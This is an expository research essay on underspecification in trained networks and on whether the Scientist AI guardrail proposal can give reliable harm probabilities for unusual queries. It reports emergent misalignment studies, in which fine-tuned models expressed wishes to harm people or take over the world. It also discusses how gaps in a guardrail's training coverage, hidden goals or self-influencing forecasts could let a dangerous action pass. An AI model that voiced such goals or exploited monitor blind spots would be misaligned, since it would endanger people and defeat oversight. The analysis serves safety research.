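McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran a large early experiment of this kind. They took BERT, a language model trained on general text, and trained it further on the MNLI dataset. Each query is a pair of sentences, and the network must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They repeated this training 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer.

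They then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, which would wrongly mean that "The pilot thanked the nurse" implies "The nurse thanked the pilot". The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ordinary MNLI pairs and on four kinds of HANS pair for which this shortcut is wrong.

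| Kind of pair | Lowest of 100 | Average | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Sentences with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Sentences with "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Guessing would get 50 percent of the HANS pairs right. On three of the four kinds of pair, networks that differed only in the random choices made during training ranged from nearly always wrong to better than guessing. On the fourth kind, passive sentences, those choices made almost no difference, and the networks got 99 percent of the pairs wrong on average. The mistake is like concluding from "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" that the nurse thanked the pilot.

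The HANS pairs may have been rare under the training distribution rather than outside its support, since MNLI contains some pairs that share most of their words although neither sentence implies the other. In that case, perfect training would have made the 100 networks give the same predictions on the HANS pairs, but actual training might never reach that point. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the networks that did relatively well on these pairs and those that relied on the shortcut lay in separate basins of the loss (regions of low loss separated by higher loss).

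### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. This is a problem when the predictors behave differently on other data.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so the number of infected people $I$ follows

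$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\Big(\beta-\frac1D\Big)I.$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta-1/D$. For example, $\beta=0.15$ with $D=20$ and $\beta=1.1$ with $D=1$ both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

$$1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D},$$

which is 30 percent in the first case and 0.4 percent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting started. They had generated the data from the same model, so even the correct family of curves did not settle the forecast.

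The same study found similar behaviour in large networks. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random initialization of their last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more from network to network on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

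### Test questions that training never included

Researchers can rarely check whether a test question lies outside the support. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, could check because they generated all the training data. They trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave the models coordinates. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data.

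Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model, training it further on the narrower task of giving the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions combined cities from both groups. No such question appeared at any stage of training, so these queries were outside the support, although each had a definite correct answer.

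The models' losses after the first stage of training were all within a 5 percent range. After fine-tuning, the median model was correct to within 10 degrees on 89 percent of new questions of the familiar kind. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent, with most models near the bottom, while random angles would be correct about 6 percent of the time. The small differences in loss poorly predicted accuracy on mixed questions, since only two of the 15 most accurate models were among the 27 with the lowest loss.

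Next, Yang and Park tried to improve two poor models by training them to match a good model's next-token probabilities on the original kind of text. The KL divergence from the good model fell from 0.06 to 0.03 for one and from 0.10 to 0.02 for the other, but accuracy on the mixed questions was still about 7 percent. Closely matching the good model on the training distribution therefore did not make the poor models match it on the mixed questions, which were outside that distribution. Training them to match the good model's internal activations instead raised accuracy to 27 or 28 percent.

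Success on these queries also depended on related queries in the training data. When Yang and Park removed every statement connecting the two groups of cities from the first stage of training, none of 30 fine-tuning runs exceeded 20 percent.

Seeds also matter in models trained on ordinary text. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten versions of Pythia-410M on facts about invented people and asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 30 to 54 percent. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured the KL divergence on ordinary text between Pythia models trained with different seeds. Their predictions ended up similar for frequent words, but for rare words they were further apart than at the start of training. Larger models converged more, but the largest had only 410 million parameters.

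### Fine-tuning on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported another example, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way. According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected after seeing results, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

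Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on secure and insecure code, with two random seeds, and had each version complete 240 neutral sentences three times. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds when fine-tuned on insecure code. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference between the secure and insecure versions was 3.1 points with one seed and 4.4 with the other. Three more models showed a significant effect with only one seed. Their scores moved in the same direction with the other seed, so the seed may have changed the size of the effect more than its direction.

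Details of training can also lead networks with nearly equal scores on the trained task to give very different answers to other questions. One DeepSeek run had learned 93 percent of the insecure-code skill after 8 of 40 steps, before any significant misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned GPT-4o with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 3 percent of the default. Compared with training at the default rate, this preserved 98 percent of task performance and reduced misalignment by about three quarters.

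It is less clear that networks with equal training *losses* also answer differently on new kinds of input, because the loss can keep falling after the score has levelled off. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that was clearly better aligned than another with a similar or higher training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

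The result also depends on the model's state before fine-tuning. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to versions of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. The saved versions also differed before fine-tuning. In one test, the prompt contained sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer was not 4. OLMo3-32B scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion, while its training loss appeared stable.

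Small changes to the fine-tuning data can also have large effects. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content. Putting the harmful examples in code form roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect also depends on the length of the responses in the training data.

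These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning can change answers that its loss does not score. They are weaker evidence about queries outside the support of all training. A dataset of insecure code does not contain questions about unhappy marriages, but the model had probably trained on many such questions earlier. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built an artificial version of the experiment in which they controlled every stage. Misalignment still spread from one combination of topic and task to others during fine-tuning, but the first stage of training had already covered every combination they tested.

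### What fills the gap

The loss does not constrain the answer to an unsampled query, but training produces some answers more often than others. A learning method's *inductive bias* is its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. It comes from the architecture, the initial weights and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). When a model is trained in stages, the weights from one stage are the initial weights for the next.

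*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues that isolates the effect of initial weights. A "teacher" network has ten outputs for classifying handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten digit outputs. A "student" network starts from the same initial weights and learns to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never trains on digit images, labels or the teacher's digit outputs.

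The student's loss does not include its digit outputs, so the loss would be the same whatever digit answers the final layer produced. Yet *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student classifies more than 50 percent of real digits correctly with only three extra outputs, while guessing would give 10 percent. The digit outputs and the extra outputs depend on the same inner layers. Because the student starts with the same initial weights as the teacher, learning the extra outputs apparently changes those layers in a way that also improves its digit answers. In the weather station's lookup table, by contrast, the entry for P(A and B) stayed at its initial value because nothing connected it to the other entries.

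Emergent misalignment is also partly predictable from the original model's activations. Li and colleagues used those activations to measure each test prompt's distance from the fine-tuning prompts. Closer prompts generally drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 experiments. This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the strongest correlation. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from activations before fine-tuning and explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation.

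The kind of request also matters. In experiments by Askin and colleagues, a model trained to give harmful answers as a tutor was more likely to give them when tutoring in another subject than when doing another task in the same subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that, for a given pair of subject areas, a simple quantitative relationship often predicts behaviour in one from behaviour in the other.

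One proposed explanation is that the original model already represents something like a malicious character, which fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations that could be used to increase or reduce misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that such a structure exists before fine-tuning, which would help explain why fine-tuning on different subjects can have similar effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27, 35 and 27 percent, respectively, of the same set of prompts unrelated to their training.

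Li and colleagues doubt that one such structure explains every case. In one model, fine-tuning on medical and on financial advice shifted activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction to reduce the medical model's misalignment increased it instead. The inductive bias seems real, but which answers it favours depends on the fine-tuning data. The 2026 Scientist AI safety case's claim that dangerous predictors are rare therefore depends on how often training produces them.

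### Shared structure and shared errors

A consistent inductive bias may lead networks to reuse what they learned on familiar queries and answer many new ones correctly, though the loss doesn't guarantee this. Retrained networks often agree. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) measured the preference for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences in language models trained with three seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, although in a tenth of the conditions it was 0.16 or more. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar internal structure in four small models with different seeds.

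Good behaviour can also spread beyond the training examples. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on good answers for a single combination of subject and task. In most cases, misalignment fell to near zero on a broad set of other questions, whichever task had originally caused it. However, *An Emergent Mirage* found that a rapid recovery of this kind was largely due to differences in response length, so such results call for caution.

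But networks can also agree on wrong answers. On the passive sentences in HANS, the 100 BERT networks agreed almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of separately developed models also often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more similar errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because a surprising outcome makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction, and some sets of questions contain more surprises. The models also learned from much of the same text, so their shared errors may come from the data as much as from any common inductive bias.

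Asking several models helps less when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, which was below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

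Disagreement between retrained copies of a network is therefore good evidence that training has not determined the answer, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct. For example, a majority vote among McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks would have been wrong on almost all the passive sentences.

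## The 2025 Scientist AI proposal and its claim of a unique answer

Comparing retrained networks can show that training left an answer open, but not which answer is right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system in which every question would have one correct answer and training would lead towards it. Bengio and colleagues worry that AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals, could escape human control, so Scientist AI would only explain and predict.

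The 2025 proposal would also use Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was too high. This use depends on good answers to unusual questions, because the most dangerous actions are often ones that nobody has tried.

### Theories and answers

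The design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that explain the data, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. The prior favors shorter theories, halving with each extra bit of description. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors. There are too many theories to average exactly, so the inference machine is a neural network that learns to approximate the average. In the terms used so far, this network is the predictor and the exact average is its target.

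Suppose the weather station's records contain no hail. One theory is that the ferry sails on time 90 percent of the time in any weather. Another is the same except that the ferry never sails in hail. Both fit the records equally well and make hail equally likely, but the theory with the exception takes three more bits to write down, so its prior is one eighth as large. The records leave that ratio unchanged. If these are the only theories, the probability that the ferry sails on time in hail is

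$$\tfrac{8}{9}\times0.9+\tfrac{1}{9}\times0=0.8.$$

### The claim and its history

According to Bengio and colleagues, Scientist AI "does not have degrees of freedom in its choice of output". Their reason is that every query has a unique correct probability according to the world model. The global optimum of a Bayesian training objective gives this probability, and the inference machine approximates it. At the optimum, they write, the system could not select any other response, such as one intended to influence the world.

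A unique answer matters for the safety argument because, according to the Scientist AI proposal, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and *affordances* (the range of actions open to it). A system that can only return the correct probability has very few affordances. If several answers were equally good, a hidden goal inside the network could determine which one the network gives.

Bengio made an early version of the claim in his May 2023 blog post *AI Scientists*, writing that as the networks grow and train for longer, "we are guaranteed that they will converge toward the Bayesian optimal answers". His follow-up, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, is more guarded. It says that more computation could in principle achieve zero training error, and warns that a network may miss important hypotheses. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026)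 later gave a formal safety argument.

Bengio and colleagues also concede in the 2025 paper that a real network will only approximate the optimum. They treat the resulting error mainly as something more computation would reduce. But even at the optimum, the uniqueness theorem does not determine the answers to unsampled queries.

### How a GFlowNet learns

The paper relies largely on *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, to train the system. Log loss needs examples drawn from the target distribution, and nobody can supply theories drawn from the true posterior. But for any one theory, one can in principle compute the prior times the likelihood, which equals the posterior once divided by the sum of these products over all theories. A GFlowNet learns to generate each object $x$ with probability proportional to a *reward* $R(x)$, here the prior times the likelihood, without knowing that sum.

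The network builds each object in steps. For a causal theory, a step might add one link between a cause and an effect. A *forward policy* $P_F$ gives the probability of each next step. Since different sequences of steps can lead to the same object, a *backward policy* $P_B$ gives a distribution over the paths that could have produced it. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, train both policies to satisfy

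$$Z\,P_F(\tau)=R(x)\,P_B(\tau|x)$$

for every path $\tau$ to every object $x$, where $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward. The loss on a path is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides.

Summing the equation over all the paths that end at $x$ gives $Z\,P(x)=R(x)$, because the backward probabilities sum to 1. Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the network generates $x$. Summing again over all objects shows that $Z$ is the total reward, so the network generates each object with probability proportional to its reward.

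Because this derivation uses every path, Whitammer and colleagues require the loss to be zero on all complete paths. If training minimizes an average loss instead, they require the policy that chooses the training paths to give every path a positive probability (*full support*). They state the same condition for two older GFlowNet losses. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) likewise warns that a small loss, or a loss measured only on sampled paths, does not imply exact sampling.

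In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that zero loss on the GFlowNet objective gives exactly the desired probability, and that the solution is unique except where the probability is undefined. They don't mention full support in that passage.

A GFlowNet can have more than one optimum even with full support, but this does no harm. For example, if a network can build a word by adding letters at either end, many different forward policies generate each finished word with the correct probability.

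### Three theories, of which training visits two

Suppose there are three theories, $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$, with rewards 1, 1 and 8. The network builds each in a single step, so the backward probability is always 1. The correct $Z$ is 10, and the correct probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

If training visits only $T_1$ and $T_2$, zero loss requires $Z\,P(T_1)=1$ and $Z\,P(T_2)=1$. The remaining probability goes to $T_3$:

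$$P(T_3)=1-\frac{2}{Z}$$

Any $Z$ of at least 2 satisfies these conditions:

| $Z$ | $P(T_1)$ | $P(T_2)$ | $P(T_3)$ | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 |

Once training also visits $T_3$, zero loss requires $1-2/Z=8/Z$, and only $Z=10$ remains.

Now suppose a guardrail has to evaluate an action that is certain to cause harm if $T_3$ is true and harmless otherwise. The correct probability of harm is 0.8. A world model with $Z=2$ gives 0, and its training loss is just as low.

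GFlowNets usually train on objects that they generate themselves, which rules out some of these solutions. A network with $Z=4$ would generate $T_3$ half the time, and its loss there would be nonzero because $Z\,P(T_3)$ is 2 instead of 8. But a network with $Z=2$ never generates $T_3$, so the error never enters its loss. *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if the loss is zero on a network's own samples, the network matches the reward on every object it can generate and assigns zero probability to the rest.

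Most networks cannot output a probability of exactly zero, but they can come close enough for the same problem to arise. If $Z=2$ and $P(T_3)$ is one in a million, the average loss on the network's own samples is only 0.00023, even though the network almost never generates a theory that it should generate 80 percent of the time. As with the ferry query, a million samples would have a 37 percent chance of not including $T_3$.

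### Full support in practice

The standard remedy is to make the network occasionally take a random step, which gives every path nonzero probability. Suppose it does so a tenth of the time, choosing uniformly among ten options. If a theory takes 50 steps, none of which the network would otherwise choose, the probability of building it is about $10^{-100}$, so even though the training policy has full support, no actual run will find that theory.

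Less extreme cases occur in experiments. In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) trained a GFlowNet with random steps on a target with two separate regions of high reward. The GFlowNet put most of its probability in one of them. They then added a second network that looks for high-reward objects the main network gives too little probability. This helped the main network find such objects sooner and match its targets more closely. But the second network also learns from its own samples plus some random steps, so it may miss a remote region too.

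Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, work out how much a small loss guarantees. Let $p$ be the distribution that the network generates and $p^*$ the correct one. When each object has a single path, their bound is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)\;\le\;c\,\sqrt{2\,r\,L}.$$

Here $L$ is half the average squared log ratio in training, and $c$ is the sum of the differences $|p-p^*|$ over all objects. The coverage ratio $r$ is the largest value, over all objects, of an object's share of that sum divided by its probability in training.

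If training visits $T_3$ once in a million samples in the network with $Z=4$, then $L$ is about 0.000001, but $r$ is 500,000 and $c$ is 0.6. The bound is then 0.59. This guarantee is weak because the network really is far off, with an actual value of 0.42. If training never visits $T_3$, $r$ is infinite and the bound is, in the paper's words, "valid but vacuous". Engineers cannot compute $r$ in a realistic problem, because they would have to know where the network is wrong.

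Hu and colleagues also prove a convergence rate for training, up to an error that depends on what the network can express, but their result for sampling accuracy again assumes good coverage. They note that some changes to a network's weights have no first-order effect on the training objects but may still affect objects outside the support. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows with the divergence between the training distribution and the target.

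Poor coverage is also easy to overlook. da Silva, Alves and colleagues (*When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, 2025) found that popular measures of progress, such as the number of high-reward objects discovered, do not reliably show whether a network has learned the right distribution. A measure based on random subsets of objects tracked the true error closely and needed as little as a thousandth of the computation. They also constructed simple targets that certain graph-based networks cannot represent, so even perfect coverage would not be enough for those networks to learn them.

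In realistic problems, a GFlowNet trains on only a tiny fraction of the possible objects, so its accuracy on the others depends on generalization, as Shen, Bengio and colleagues observe in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023). On biochemical tasks small enough to check exactly, their networks often still generated low-reward objects too frequently after tens of thousands of training rounds. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) found that the functions these networks learn have a structure that helps them generalize. But it also found that the networks were sensitive to training on samples they had not generated themselves, and designers would try to widen coverage with this kind of training.

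### Theories that the search misses

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and compare training to a visually impaired person using an altimeter to look for all the mountains in the world. The person can use reasoning to guess where the next mountain is, but can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot.

In his follow-up post, Bengio calls missing hypotheses the "really serious danger", because they can make the system confidently wrong about harm. False hypotheses are less worrying. They may make a guardrail too cautious, but the network generates them, so comparing them with the data can expose them. A missing hypothesis can't be found by sampling from the network. If the world model has $Z=2$, a thousand theories drawn from it will all predict that the action is harmless.

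The 2025 paper suggests confidence intervals for cases where the network has roughly found a good theory but has some details or probabilities wrong. An interval calculated from the network's own samples would not help with $T_3$, because it would be narrow and close to zero.

Once someone proposes $T_3$, though, the mistake is obvious, since the reward is 8 and the network's estimate is close to 0. The Scientist AI proposal would therefore give the system all existing human theories as candidates. This seems a good remedy for theories that people already know. It would still leave out theories that people have also missed, and the proposal acknowledges that nobody can guarantee finding those.

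If the rewards are wrong, even zero loss on every path gives the wrong posterior. The rewards depend on the likelihood of the data under each theory, which can be as hard to compute as the answers to other questions about the theory, so Bengio and colleagues expect to use the inference machine for this as well. They note that the machine will tend to underestimate the likelihood when a theory's predictions take a lot of computation. This can be useful, as when a chemist prefers an approximate theory of large molecules to quantum equations that nobody can solve.

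### The posterior and the network

The claim of a unique answer conflates a fact about the posterior with a fact about the network. In the hail example, the prior and the records determine the posterior answer, 0.8, whether or not anyone trains a network. The same is true of any condition that has positive probability under the prior together with the data.

This answer depends heavily on the prior because the records contain no hail. In a different description language, the theory with the exception might need only one extra bit instead of three, which would give it a weight of one third and make the answer 0.6. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories. The correct answer is unique for a given prior, but it can still predict the ferry's behavior poorly.

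By contrast, training does not determine the network's answer unless the training queries involve hail. More computation helps only if some of it is used to train on such queries. The paper is therefore right that such a query has a unique correct probability, but this does not imply that training determines the network's answer.

### Contradictory conditions

The paper does discuss one exception, a condition with probability zero. If someone asks how likely the ferry is to sail on time on a day when it both rains and doesn't rain, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 and any answer fits, as with the ball that supposedly flew 30 metres. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the principle in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They worry that a system could choose its answers to influence events, and they propose to detect and reject contradictory questions.

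Such a filter would remove questions that have no correct answer, but it would keep the question about hail, which is consistent. The network's answer to that question would therefore still be undetermined.

A long scenario may also contradict itself in a way that only emerges after a great deal of reasoning. A network's estimate of the scenario's probability can't reliably show whether it is impossible or just very unlikely. This difference matters because a condition with a probability of one in a trillion has a definite posterior, while an impossible one has none. Rejecting every very improbable condition would be safer, but the guardrail then would not assess some of the unusual situations people need it for.

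A scenario may be self-consistent and still contradict the data, which matters for how the proposal handles self-fulfilling predictions. If a forecast gives a 95 percent chance that shops will run out of bottled water, people may rush to buy it and make the forecast correct. A forecast of 5 percent might keep them calm and also turn out to be correct. Accuracy alone does not favour either forecast, so the system would have a choice between them.

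To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would ask for the probability in a hypothetical world where the forecast has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. That question can have a single answer. But they acknowledge that if the hypothetical world is inconsistent with the training data, the conditional probability is again undefined and any answer could appear valid. They would also have a second copy of Scientist AI judge whether revealing the answer might cause harm. This copy is also a trained network, so its judgement is only as reliable as its training on such questions.

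### Choosing the training queries

Bengio and colleagues have a good reply to the worry about unsampled queries, which is that designers can choose what to train on. A network that learns from recorded questions and answers depends on what people happened to record, but the inference machine can also train on synthetic examples from the world model. They compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page but allow a computer to generate endless games, including many unlike any that people have played. They expect synthetic examples to help most with situations that are rare in real data and dangerous to get wrong.

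This works in the hail example. The designers draw a theory from the posterior, use it to simulate a day with hail, and record whether the ferry sails on time. Over many repetitions, the ferry sails on time in 80 percent of the simulations. A network trained on these examples learns the correct posterior answer even though the station has never recorded hail.

Designers could mix random text into the training data so that every possible question has some probability. In theory, this would make the optimal answer unique for every question whose condition has positive probability, as the paper claims. In practice, it would achieve very little. If random questions have 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, each question has a probability of $10^{-200}$, and the error bound for a query that rare doesn't rule out any answer. Designers therefore have to concentrate on the questions that matter,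 which means anticipating what users will ask and how a hostile agent might try to get past the guardrail.

Synthetic examples also have the same gaps as the world model. If the world model omits $T_3$, every simulated outcome of the action is harmless. The inference machine can then train on the right question, match its training data perfectly and still return a harm probability of 0 instead of 0.8.

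Bengio and colleagues suggest extra computation when a question is difficult or unfamiliar. Before answering, the system would search for explanations that reduce its uncertainty, and it might generate synthetic examples to correct the network. This would in effect add the user's question to the training distribution, as Mishra and colleagues did with their unlabelled data. It may be the most promising answer to the coverage problem, but the system would have to recognize which questions need the extra computation, or do it for all of them. It would also have to find the theories that matter for each question.

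*The Scientist AI*, a later overview from LawZero, the organisation developing the system, allows that some unwanted tendencies may remain after training. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues consider what would happen if the part that estimates probabilities ended up with "unstated implicit preferences". They expect such preferences would be harder to hide if the system had to give explicit causal reasons.

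## The 2026 Scientist AI safety case and its coverage requirement

The 2025 proposal claimed a unique answer to every query without saying which queries training must include. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which a team led by Bengio published in July 2026, adds a coverage requirement. For networks that fall short of the optimum, it also gives a theorem that bounds the chance of training a dangerous one. According to LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), this chance is "extremely small" under stated conditions, though the case rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee.

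### Two requirements on the training loss

In the 2026 paper, a query asks how probable a statement is under some condition. Let $x$ be the whole query, $q(x)$ the predictor's answer and $p(x)$ the target, which is the Bayesian posterior. Let $J(q)$ be the training loss, measured from its floor. Requirement 3.34 is that

$$J(p)=0\quad\text{and}\quad J(q)>0\ \text{ for every } q\neq p.$$

The coverage requirement makes the posterior the only optimum over the whole query family, because two predictors count as different if they disagree on even one query. The designers' objective has to meet this requirement, but the team neither constructs such an objective nor proves that training on a realistic set of queries would provide one.

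Requirement 5.17 describes the objective further. The loss must be an average over the training query distribution,

$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[J_x(q)\big],$$

and the safety queries must together have probability at least $\tau$ under $\pi$. These are the questions about harm that the guardrail asks before the system releases an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts this at 55 percent. The system then asks how likely harm is if it releases that number, and how likely harm is if it withholds it. In the example the first probability is 30 percent. If the second is 1 percent, releasing the number raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. The system withholds its answer when the rise reaches a threshold $\alpha$.

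Suppose each query's loss $J_x$ depends only on the answer to that query, as it does with log loss. The two requirements then imply that $\pi$ gives every query a positive probability. Otherwise, a predictor could differ from the posterior on a query to which $\pi$ gives probability zero and still have a loss of zero, which Requirement 3.34 allows only for the posterior.

The paper allows $J_x$ to depend on other answers. When it does, a query can have probability zero without violating the requirement. For the weather station, a penalty for incoherence could determine P(A and B) from the correct answers for rain, wind, and "rain or wind". But every answer must affect at least one term sampled during training, and together those terms must allow only one value for that answer.

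The minimum weight $\tau$ applies to the safety queries as a group. If there are a thousand of them and $\tau=0.1$, designers can give one query nearly all of that weight and each of the others one part in a trillion. Both requirements then hold, but an excess log loss of 0.0001 still allows almost any answer to 999 of the thousand. A separate condition prevents some uneven choices by requiring $\pi$ to give equal weight to queries that differ only by a relabelling of equally likely futures. If a fair coin will decide which of two identical ferries sails, matching questions about the two ferries must be equally common in training. This condition doesn't help with a query whose relabelled versions are all rare.

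### Finite, but far too many

The paper limits queries to a fixed maximum length, which makes their number finite. This removes the earlier problem that a loss close to the floor didn't limit the worst error on an infinite list. When the list is finite and every query has positive weight, a loss close enough to the floor does limit it.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are still $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, strings of 20 tokens. If training spread its weight evenly over them, the earlier error bound would guarantee an answer within 0.1 of the posterior only once the excess log loss fell to about $2\times10^{-96}$. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only one in $10^{60}$ is a sensible question, $10^{34}$ remain. At a billion queries a second, asking each once would take about $3\times10^{17}$ years.

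Twenty tokens is also short for a safety query, which has to describe the original question, the number the system is about to release and perhaps the conversation so far.

### Convergence on the queries people ask

For its accuracy argument, the paper uses a weaker condition than a correct answer to every query. Assumption 4.13 concerns the deployment query distribution $\lambda$. It says that as training continues, the predictor $q_t$ converges to the posterior in the sense that, for some error margin $\delta_t$ that shrinks to zero,

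$$\lambda\big(|q_t(x)-p(x)|>\delta_t\big)\to 0.$$

In other words, ever fewer of the queries that arise in use have an error larger than an ever smaller margin.

If the query family is finite and the loss goes to zero, this follows from Requirement 3.34, because the answer to every query then converges. The team therefore has to assume that training can drive the loss to zero, and it leaves the size of the error after a given amount of computation to future work.

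If $J$ is the excess log loss, the earlier bound of $M\varepsilon$ on the average KL divergence in use still applies after finite training. With Pinsker's inequality, it gives

$$\lambda\big(|q(x)-p(x)|>\delta\big)\le\frac{M\varepsilon}{2\delta^2}.$$

Suppose designers draw half of the training queries from the same distribution as users' queries, so that no query is more than $M=2$ times as common in use as in training. With an excess loss of $\varepsilon=0.0001$, at most 1 percent of answers in use are off by more than 0.1. That would be a good result for a weather service, but a guardrail that screens a million actions could still make 10,000 errors of that size.

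Assumption 4.13 implies a property the team calls *epistemic caution*. A predictor fails at level $\rho$ on a query if its probability is within $\rho/2$ of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than $\rho$ away from that same value. With $\rho=0.1$, a predictor fails if it gives an action a 3 percent chance of causing harm when the posterior gives 12 percent. Every such failure is an error of more than $\rho/2$, so the assumption makes failures rare once $\delta_t$ is below $\rho/2$. This guarantee holds only if the assumption does.

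In Remark 4.15, the team concedes that "the guarantee we provide is distributional". After any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries, much as a well-established scientific theory can fail when tested under new conditions. The team suggests wider safety margins for critical uses, but a margin based on typical errors may be too small for a query with an unusually large error.

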